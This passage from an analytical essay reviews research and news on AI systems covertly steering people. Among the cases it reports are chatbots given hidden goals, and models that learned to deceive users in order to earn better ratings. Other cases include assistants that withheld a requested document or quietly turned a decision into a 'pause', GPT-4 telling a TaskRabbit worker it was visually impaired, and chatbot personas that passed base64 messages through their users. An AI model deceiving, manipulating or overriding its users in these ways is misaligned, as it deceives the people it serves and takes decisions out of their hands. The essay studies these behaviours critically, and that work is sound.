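The newer experiments with hidden goals fit this pattern. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, 13 per cent of those who had used the manipulative assistant for the purchases mentioned signs of an ulterior motive afterwards, as did 29 per cent of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics. For the emotional problems, the figures were 8 and 10 per cent. Most people described even the manipulative assistants as helpful. Nobody asked them directly about hidden motives, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention.

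The difference between 13 and 29 per cent is six people, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the tactics made the assistant easier to catch without making it more effective, and plain advice would be a better way for an AI to steer people unnoticed.

Google DeepMind's researchers asked people how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that the chatbot was balanced and that its main priority was helping them make the best decision for themselves. On investments, the AI that was told not to deceive averaged 3.6 for balance and 3.8 for priority, even though it had a hidden goal in every conversation. On health supplements it averaged 2.5 and 2.7. So people were most suspicious on the one topic where it failed to beat the cards. Suspicion may have protected them, or the chatbot's repetitiveness may have made it less convincing and more obviously biased. Three topics are too few to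 tell which explanation is right.

Labeling a message as AI-written doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing*, reports on an experiment with over 1,500 Americans, most of whom believed the labels. Policy messages moved participants' views by almost 10 points whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author.

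Believing that they are talking to an AI may even make people less guarded. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but an AI wrote all the replies. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies had said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, so there was little point in arguing with it. The questions were trivial, but the minister might also see little point in questioning her adviser's ranking.

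Telling people what the AI is trying to do weakens its persuasion more than a plain label does. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested this on 60 UK policy issues, chosen because earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive on them. Before the conversation, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's intention to persuade and printed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue, while a plain label had little effect.

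The minister already knows that her adviser is an AI, so a plain label wouldn't tell her anything new. The card would help her more, but only if someone knew what to print on it. These researchers could copy out the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. But if the preference for handing over work came from the adviser's training, its instructions might not mention it, and the minister could read them in full on the card and be wrongly reassured.

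People's sense of being in control is also a poor guide to whether they are being steered. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the US, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. Most said AI made them more able to shape their own lives, and they kept using it after serious failures. One business owner's chatbot repeatedly said it would finish an investor presentation, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her overall, including to leave a religious cult.

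A medical student in the study said he couldn't lose trust in his chatbot because he had never had any, but he kept consulting it after it gave him a wrong figure about an investment. Someone can therefore rely on an AI without trusting it much, and a survey about trust might miss that reliance. Some participants may really have gained control of their lives, but the study recorded how they felt, and the researchers warn that the feeling may not match any lasting improvement in what people can do.

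### A letter that reverses the decision

An assistant can also carry out something other than what a person has decided for themselves. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested this with 360 Americans who managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They first worked with an AI assistant on a letter encouraging others to invest. The lead investor then pulled out, and all 360 decided to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their investment. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies.

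For 60 of these people, the assistant wrote a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of them sent it. Seven had the letter corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. The group rated how much the assistant had questioned their decision at an average of 2.6 out of 7, almost the same as the rating from people whose assistant had obeyed.

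Open disagreement had a different effect. When the assistant argued with the decision, or asked permission to give its view, only 47 to 61 per cent of people sent a letter, compared with 88 per cent when it obeyed. But every letter they sent was the cancellation they had asked for. The quiet assistant hardly reduced the number of people who sent a letter, but most of them sent the wrong one.

Not all of the 45 people who sent those letters acted against their own wishes. Afterwards, 34 of them said they wanted a suspension. Even among people whose assistant obeyed, 43 per cent ended up preferring one, so many people were already partly inclined towards what the substituted letter requested. The clearest cases are the 11 people who sent the suspension letter and still said they wanted to cancel. Yang asked about their wishes only after they had acted, so they may have missed the change, or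 noticed it and not minded.

These people had an easier job than the minister, since they could compare one short letter with an instruction they had just given. If people can miss a reversed decision on a single page, she is unlikely to notice a slight bias across three years of rankings without a record to check.

### How strong open persuasion has become

Some AIs are now better at arguing than people are, though none of this requires that they be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading models with several groups of human persuaders over nearly 19,000 text conversations. In conversations about UK policies, which typically lasted 14 minutes, the AIs moved people's views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, and professional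 canvassers by about 7. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap.

The AIs' advantage came from how much they could write. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the partner had lied.

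The minister has some protection that these people lacked, because her adviser must fit its case on one page. That limit would remove much of the advantage that the debaters lost to. The adviser would still choose what went on the page, so its influence would depend more on that choice and on her trust in it.

In another test, the AI and the canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. Persuasiveness may also depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

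The effects faded, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation test, people who had talked to the AI were no more generous with a new bonus. An AI that needed to change people's views for good would have to keep talking to them. The fading would matter less if the AI needed only a minister's signature on a contract, because the contract would stay signed after the effect on her views had faded.

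### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

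Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views are spread), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The two treatments differed in more than secrecy, so the results don't show that people resist influence they can't see. The hidden chatbot could argue only when someone raised the policy, and most people probably don't discuss economic policy with a chatbot often. If only one person in ten ever raised it, an average shift of 1 point would mean a shift of 10 points among those who did. The open conversation kept everyone on the subject. It also came after the eight weeks of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade.

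The card experiment is a better test of secrecy itself, because everyone in it had a conversation about the policy and only some knew its purpose. The AI was less persuasive to those who knew. Together, the two experiments suggest that secrecy helps an AI once a conversation has started but removes most of its chances to start one, because it has to wait for people to bring up the subject.

That weakens any scenario in which an AI slowly and secretly converts the public to a cause. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks AI's persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues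 that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use the technology. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close election, but an AI would need to reach a great many voters to produce it.

The minister's case is less affected. Her adviser doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up, because she asks it for forty papers a day. Unlike the hidden chatbot, it usually doesn't have to argue against a view she already holds, because she has no view on most of those papers until she reads the summary. She is more like the people choosing a fitness tracker or an investment fund, who had asked for help with a decision and were strongly influenced by an AI with a hidden goal.

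But those people were making small or imaginary choices and answered within minutes. The eight-week study had a realistic setting but tested a different kind of influence. A closer match would be an experiment in which an adviser with a hidden goal helped people for weeks with decisions they cared about. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether the large effects of hidden advice shrink in ordinary life as much as the effects of hidden argument seem to.

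### Whether models do this without instructions

The models in the studies of hidden goals and persuasion were following instructions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues asked whether a model might learn to manipulate people without being told to. They trained fairly small models to earn good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to get them dishonestly. For example, a booking assistant told users that a failed booking had gone through, and a model acting as a therapist encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted that encouragement.

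When only 2 per cent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved normally with everyone else. A safety test on typical users could therefore have missed this manipulation. Extra safety training and filtering out bad examples helped in some cases but made the manipulation subtler in others.

This is the best experimental support for the idea in Oberman's model that an AI rewarded for approval could learn to manipulate its users. Nobody chose manipulation as a goal, although the researchers did choose the reward. Simulated users may be easier to exploit than people, and the models learned only to seek good ratings. The results don't show how a habit of pleasing users would turn into an aim that takes power away from them.

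Later work found mixed results for models without such training. When Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in the Google DeepMind study but no instruction to manipulate, 8.8 per cent of its replies to real people about public policy contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear. In conversations with simulated people, 22 per cent of its replies contained a cue when it had a hidden goal, compared with fewer than 2 per cent when it was told simply to help the person decide, so most of the manipulation came with the goal. Another AI counted the cues. It did well on clear cases but often disagreed with human raters on borderline ones.

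Yang tested six widely used models on their own and found something less expected. Each model spent ten rounds discussing a simulated executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. In some runs the executive defended the decision throughout, then abruptly asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others the executive came to regret the decision, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return. When Yang made the same requests to five of the models with no earlier conversation, they wrote all 130 documents. After the ten rounds, the six models withheld the document in 73 of 270 runs. They also made unrequested changes to 71 of the 197 documents they wrote, mostly by adding apologies or softer language.

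They did worse when the user changed course mid-conversation. A simulated founder who had been preparing to take the company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The model wrote that email in only 9 of 90 responses. It withheld the email in 45, and in the other 36 it wrote one that described the decision as a pause or a delay. This is the same kind of substitution that 45 of Yang's 60 participants sent, but here no researcher had asked for it.

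It is less clear whether these models had aims of their own. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the document about Alex in only 4 of 45 runs, and it resisted the executive's change of course in either direction. It seems to have still been following the user's earlier aims. If the executive had started with the opposite view, the model would have defended that view instead.

Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 behaved differently, agreeing to rule Alex out in 29 of 30 runs but to offer the job back in only 31 of 60. Keeping the same preference when the user's wishes reverse would be one sign of an aim. But the two requests were not exact opposites, and a cautious assistant might have good reasons to question an abrupt job offer more than an announcement. Neither model showed the preference without the earlier conversation. The preference also didn't bring either model more work, money or authority, which is what the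 minister's adviser gained from its rankings.

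## What conversations with deployed chatbots show

In most of the experiments, researchers gave the AI its hidden goal. Records of everyday chatbot use avoid that problem, but they rarely show what people wanted before a conversation or did after it. In the largest study of such records, researchers looked for people handing their judgement over to an AI. A smaller and less systematic investigation looked for AIs that seemed to be getting people to work for them.

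### Handing judgement to Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Its co-authors Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study covers three kinds of distortion. A conversation could give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values.

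To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those where the question hardly arose, such as technical work, and those where the user had malicious intent. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion.

| What the conversation could distort | What would count as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| **Beliefs** | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
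| **Value judgements** | The user trusts only the AI on moral questions | 1 in 2,100 |
| **Actions** | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are for the "potential" for distortion, so they count conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not they did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls what medicine patients can get and much of what they understand about their illness. The potential for distortion exists even if the doctor always acts in the patient's interest.

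Signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief, appeared in about 5 in 10,000 conversations for distorted beliefs and 2 in 10,000 for distorted actions. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then said the words weren't really theirs. Others became convinced they were under surveillance and ended relationships because of it. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't always tell it.

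The severe rates are also less certain than they look. Opus's ratings were within one level of human raters' more than 95 per cent of the time, but a moderate case rated severe still counts as within one level. Moderate potential for false beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential. If Opus had wrongly rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the cases it rated severe. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

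Anthropic reports that users treated Claude as an authority to a severe degree in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some called it "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. The true rate may be lower, because the classifier also flagged some conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master". But people who call a chatbot their master don't think they are directing it. Someone who calls it a tool and follows all its advice is more like the minister.

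### Why one conversation is not enough

The minister would probably get a high rating for potential distortion of her actions, because she hands over so many decisions. But she would get the same rating whether her adviser was faithful or self-serving. Any single paper might get no rating for distorting her beliefs. The researchers didn't link conversations from the same user, so they couldn't have seen a pattern across many papers.

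Anthropic concludes that users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and it told them instead of encouraging them to think for themselves. When the conversation concerned a user's beliefs, the user typically offered a suspicion, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on its answer. In those cases the user set the direction, which is evidence against Claude having a hidden aim.

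Asking for advice doesn't show whose aims the advice served, though, because the minister asked for hers too. A better test is whether Claude tended to give the same advice to people who wanted different things. If it told people to leave their partners when they seemed to want to leave, and to stay when they seemed to want to stay, it was pleasing them. If it told both groups to leave, it had a preference that didn't come from them. A set of 1.5 million conversations might be large enough to detect such a preference, but the researchers sorted them by potential harm to the user, not by what Claude advised.

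### Ratings and regret

Anthropic keeps most conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't fully explain the rise.

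The increase began around the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people giving ratings may have changed. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 50 complaints about basic mistakes and 3 worrying personal conversations. If a better model cuts the complaints to 10, the worrying conversations rise from 3 to 5 per cent of the total, even though there are still only 3 of them.

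Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that a user had acted on Claude's script or adopted its value judgement. The researchers compared different conversations, not the same people before and after, so the lower ratings don't show that people stop liking such advice once they act on it. They also used regret as one of the signs to identify these cases, which partly guaranteed low ratings. Users who acted on false beliefs, however, gave above-average ratings, and most of them still held the beliefs.

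These ratings offer some support for the assumption in Oberman's model that people who defer to an adviser rate its answers more highly. But the incentive matters only if it carries over into training. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts the answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to lead it to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers that Anthropic's preference model scored highest did not much change how often this behaviour occurred. The incentive therefore seems weaker than the users' ratings suggest, but this kind of training doesn't remove the behaviour.

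### Chatbots that "awakened"

In the Claude conversations, users usually led, but Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes cases in which the chatbot seemed to lead. Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, to find out what AIs were getting people to do. The accounts weren't a random sample, so they can't show how common such cases were. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), Lopez later estimated that there had been about 10,000 such cases at one point in 2025. That is about one for every 80,000 weekly ChatGPT users.

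The typical case began in April 2025, when an ordinary Reddit user announced that their chatbot, nearly always ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had "awakened". The user then introduced the chatbot's new persona in posts that the AI had mostly written, and stopped posting about their earlier interests. Users called the pair of human and persona a "dyad". By the summer, some accounts posted almost nothing except AI-written text, and their owners copied messages back and forth so two personas could talk to each other. Lopez called these personas "spiral personas" because they wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and their own self-awareness.

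Many pairs then started a project. Some wrote "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others made "spores", files that described one persona so that it could be recreated later or on another company's model. Users also set up online communities, campaigned for AI rights and published manifestos, many of them explicitly intended to end up in the training data of future models. Lopez at first described these projects as a very consistent development, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a March 2026 update, reports them in about 30 per cent of cases.

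In one exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of encoding data that most people can't read at sight. Their users kept passing the messages along, presumably without understanding them. Lopez decoded the messages and found rules against violence and a schedule for posting material online to spread the personas.

### What Lopez saw and what she inferred

Lopez observed what people posted, when they posted it, and how similar the wording was. She also observed that personas reappeared on other models. From this she inferred that the persona is the agent and the model is only the medium it runs on. Her main reason is that a persona can continue after its user moves from ChatGPT to another company's chatbot, so the model can't be what persists.

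A persona's reappearance on another model is weak evidence of agency. It shows that somebody carried over a good enough description of the persona, which can happen even if the persona has no goals. Lopez also found only a few transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a seed prompt. But in a later article she wrote that the behaviour usually seemed to appear spontaneously. Without the full conversations, it is hard to tell whether a project was the chatbot's idea or the user's.

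Lopez considers whether the personas might be friends with understandable wishes, parasites, or enemies preparing for a takeover. She thinks the most likely answer is that they are mostly parasites that, like tapeworms, harm their hosts without planning to. She uses "parasite" only for personas that do harm, mainly by encouraging their users' false beliefs.

### Sympathy, mirroring or a contagious text

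A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that these users may simply be altruists. The personas often wrote of an "ache" at losing their memories between chats, and anyone who believed a thinking being was suffering from this might well campaign on its behalf. The commenter compared Lopez's account to a description of Christianity that covers how Christians spread the Bible but not what they believe.

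Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity were involved, but thought that many users also acted from a sense of self-importance that the AI had encouraged. She added that good motives don't rule out parasitism, since an ant infected with a fungus might feel happy while spreading it. The commenter convincingly explains why people acted, but not how so many of them came to believe that a chatbot was suffering.

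The chatbots may have been reflecting their users' interests. Mental illness, heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, and an interest in mysticism were among the strongest predictors that someone would have a spiral persona. The few personas that opposed the spiral ideas seemed to be copying their users' opinions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot whose only goal is to agree with the user can convince even a perfectly rational one of something false. Making the chatbot stick to facts and warning the user about its flattery both help, but don't solve the problem.

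One user who had believed for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious eventually asked the chatbot whether any of it had been real. It replied, "We thought that's what you wanted." Lopez points out that this apparent admission of mirroring may itself have been an attempt to please. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would say something like this to a user who had begun to doubt it.

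Mirroring also can't easily explain why people with different interests ended up with the same ideas. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes cases in which AI sentience came up in conversations about science fiction, inventions and cosmology. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that Micky Small, a screenwriter, was doing her usual writing when ChatGPT told her that it had been with her "through lifetimes". At first she thought this was crazy, but the chatbot repeated the claim and told her that she was 42,000 years old.

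Chatbots therefore seem to have contributed something of their own to these conversations, though it may have been only a habit from training. Anthropic found that copies of its Claude Opus 4 model tended to drift towards spiritual themes, and sometimes spirals, when they talked to each other with no user to mirror.

Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the parasite is a pattern of text that can live in both people and AIs, rather than the persona or the model. The persona is a symptom, like a cough. A persona could therefore be sincere and kind while belonging to a pattern that spreads by exploiting people. If people pass on messages from personas that seem to be suffering, such messages will become more common, whether or not any AI suffers.

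A text can look designed to spread even if no AI tried to spread it, because texts that were copied less often have mostly disappeared. Suppose chatbots write 1,000 persona texts, of which 50 happen to include a request to share them. In each round, every text with the request leads to two new copies on average, every text without it leads to half a copy, and the old copies disappear. After five rounds, there are 1,600 texts with the request and about 30 without it, so 98 per cent of the surviving texts include the request.

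Two comments under *Persona Parasitology* question whether this kind of selection is happening. One argues that vaguely spiritual text holds some people's attention, so a model trained to please its users would learn to produce it. Another points out that developers create models through training, not by breeding the ones that spread best. Douglas replied that culture often changes through a mixture of planning and selection. For example, people followed good recipes for preparing food long before they knew why the recipes worked.

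### What later evidence favours

Experiments have since shown that selection can produce material much like the spiral texts. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (*Mind Viruses*, 2026) had an AI repeatedly rewrite messages meant to spread among other AI agents, and kept the versions that spread best. The messages tended to acquire language about consciousness, resonance and persistence whatever cause they promoted, including whale welfare. Some of that language may reflect the stylistic tendencies of the AI that rewrote them.

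The researchers also passed messages along a chain of up to ten agents, wiping each agent's working memory between conversations. Some messages kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a call for AI rights and became a general promise to take other minds seriously, largely losing its original purpose.

These hosts were AIs, not people, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined real activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such messages, none very successful.

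Personas can also pass from one model to another through training data. Sydney, a persona that emerged by accident in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, became famous for its unusual attitude to people. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, note that its writings entered the training data of later models. They collected stories from 12 models by five companies, prompting some only with the sentence "You are Sydney". Such an effect may not require many documents. *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions an eye condition that academics invented in 2024 and described in two obviously bogus papers. Chatbots later told people that it was real.

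However, the spiral personas could start without this route. TechRepublic reports that Lopez brought out similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the phenomenon began. The tendency must have come from ordinary training data, or from the way developers turn a model trained on it into a chatbot.

The retirement of GPT-4o also suggests that the model mattered more than the texts. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested, and retired it again in February 2026. Posts about the spiral then fell sharply. If seeds and spores could keep the personas going on any model, losing one model should have made less difference. But about half of the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still active, so the personas could continue on other models when their users were committed enough.

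Douglas predicted that distinct strains would develop within about a year, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid spread on particular websites. He wrote that if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection. In August 2026 TechRepublic was still describing a single set of themes. This counts only slightly against Douglas's account, because he had also said that strains would take longer to appear if few people were involved, and the number of posts had fallen.

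### How close these cases come to the minister's

Lopez found her cases of spiral personas by looking for people who posted in public, so she would have missed almost every persona that never encouraged anyone to post. Her sample would have been full of personas that spread even if most had no such tendency. This weakens the evidence that the personas' interest in spreading and preserving themselves is a stable aim, although it did appear among people from very different backgrounds.

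The users' actions did help the personas. People spent months distributing seeds and writing manifestos, and the campaign to bring back GPT-4o succeeded. An OpenAI employee remarked that many of the messages asking for its return were clearly written by GPT-4o. If the model aimed to survive, the campaign served that aim. But people who missed GPT-4o had their own reasons for wanting it back, and they may have used it to write the messages because they already used it for their other writing.

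Most of these users didn't make the minister's mistake about who was in charge. They saw themselves as the AI's partners or helpers, and often said openly that it had written their posts. One joked that they were "being used as copy and paste bots". If the personas did have aims, most of these people would count as knowingly working for an AI. Even the users who passed on coded messages knew they were messengers.

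Someone in the minister's position would be hard to find by either method. She thinks of her adviser as a tool, so she would have no reason to announce on Reddit that it had awakened, and she would never call it "Master".

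## AI agents that hire and pay people

Payment leaves better records than advice does. When an AI agent hires someone, there is usually a job advertisement, a bank card and often an employer named on the contract. These records make it easier to find out who set the goal, who held the money, who could have stopped the agent, and what the paid person believed. In the best-documented cases, humans set the goal and supplied the money, and the person paid was not the agent's operator.

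### The worker who asked if GPT-4 was a robot

The most famous case comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the evaluators prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

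The Alignment Research Center, which ran the test, told GPT-4 to hire a human to open an account with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs, and to get the login details. It also gave the model a TaskRabbit account, a false name (Mary Brown) and a debit card. According to *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, the card held $250, and getting a human to open the account was the model's only task at first.

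The evaluators set the goal, held the money and could have ended the test at any time, while the worker thought the client was a person with poor eyesight. The model seems to have come up with that excuse itself, though it already had a false name to use. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, wrongly files the case under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, since the model lied to do what the evaluators had asked. The test is good evidence that an AI can mislead someone it hires, but not that it had an aim of its own. The evaluators also found these versions of GPT-4 ineffective at replicating themselves without help.

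### A shop with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in the real world, opened a shop called Andon Market in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, they gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to set up a shop and run it profitably. They didn't tell it what to sell. Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, chose books, candles, prints and games, and manages the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line.

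The founders' own goal is different. Backlund says in Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* that they want to understand how AI models behave in situations that will soon be common. They can therefore achieve that goal even if the shop loses money.

Claw Times reports that Luna set up profiles on three job sites and wrote a job description within five minutes of starting. Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026) reports three hires by August, including a part-time worker.

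Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It said that putting this in the advertisement would confuse people and deter good candidates. Claw Times reports that Luna hired both workers without telling them, but at least one of them seems to have found out early. Felix Johnson told NBC News that after his interview he was impressed and "a little jarred", adding, "I mean, an AI hired me." As with GPT-4, the concealment helped the agent do what its operators had asked, in this case to staff a shop.

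Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works there, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends only on an AI's judgement. It also pays for much of what keeps Luna in business. Rent is $7,500 a month, or $270,000 over the lease, and Luna's entire budget would cover only about 13 months. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

Andon Labs could also replace Luna without much trouble, and has partly done so already. News reports differ on which Claude model Luna was using in August, but a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on a screen in the shop, and Anthropic released that model only in November. Andon Labs has therefore changed Luna's model at least once while the shop stayed open, and it would easily pass the override test.

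The staff have much less power over Luna. In June two doctors tried to buy something while Luna was offline, but the employee on duty couldn't take cash or a card because nobody had authorised it. The doctors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before their two mugs arrived broken. This resembles the minister's problem with the hospitals' purchasing on a very small scale, since the shop couldn't sell a mug without its AI. But the cause was bad organisation, and Luna gained nothing from it.

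### How Luna came to recommend a dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that an AI boss, Luna, had fired a human employee, the first such case it knew of. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), Luna's handbook required a formal written warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days and allowed dismissal if the lateness continued. Luna had lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the employee.

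The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, attributes the firing to the AI. That looks too simple given the sequence of events, which is described similarly in Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*.

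| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| **Wrote the attendance policy** | Luna |
| **Asked for a review of the employee's record against the policy** | Andon Labs |
| **Suggested a formal warning** | Luna |
| **Pointed out that the employee had already had warnings** | Andon Labs |
| **Recommended dismissal** | Luna |
| **Checked the legal and ethical implications and carried it out** | Andon Labs |

Andon Labs also asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", which sounds like a leading question. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that the people behind the project seem to have led Luna to its decision. Luna's first answer was a warning, and it changed only after they gave Luna more guidance.

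Andon Labs then replayed the scenario with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. The replay varied the AI but not the situation, so it is weak evidence of how much the human guidance mattered. A more revealing test would be to ask Luna whether the employee deserved another chance. If Luna then recommended one, the questioner's attitude would have decided the matter. If it still recommended dismissal, the reason might simply be that the employee was late for three-quarters of shifts. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

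The AI's final recommendation came partly from the founders, though someone who saw only that recommendation and the approval might think they had deferred to the AI, much as the minister does. A signature under an AI's advice is therefore not enough to tell whether the AI steered the person who signed or that person steered the AI towards the advice they wanted.

Luna had trouble directing even the people it managed. According to Barmann, it approved the employee's request to buy snacks with the company card, then changed its mind, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, it told the employee to "STOP" when they were about to leave the shop unattended. A co-worker told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". Guaranteed pay may be part of the reason for Luna's trouble, because Andon Labs pays employees even if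 they ignore Luna.

Customers had steered Andon Labs' earlier agents too. Anthropic staff talked one called Claudius, which ran a shop in their lunchroom, into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. These agents could spend money and set prices, but people with no formal authority over them often got what they wanted.

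### Renting a human

Unlike Luna's employees, who have a company behind them, people who find work through RentAHuman may not know who, if anyone, is behind the agent that hires them. Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and his cofounder Patricia Tani launched the site in February 2026. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their location, skills and hourly rate, and an agent can search the listings, book someone and pay them from a digital wallet. Agents can also post jobs, called bounties, for anyone to take. Typical jobs include collecting a parcel, attending a meeting or taking a photograph.

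JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that an AI isn't a legal person, so contract and labour law don't provide for AI agents that hire people. A worker with a complaint would have to find the human or company responsible for the agent.

Within two weeks of its launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers in more than 100 countries, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). It also reported 4.8 million visits during those two weeks, when it was in the news.

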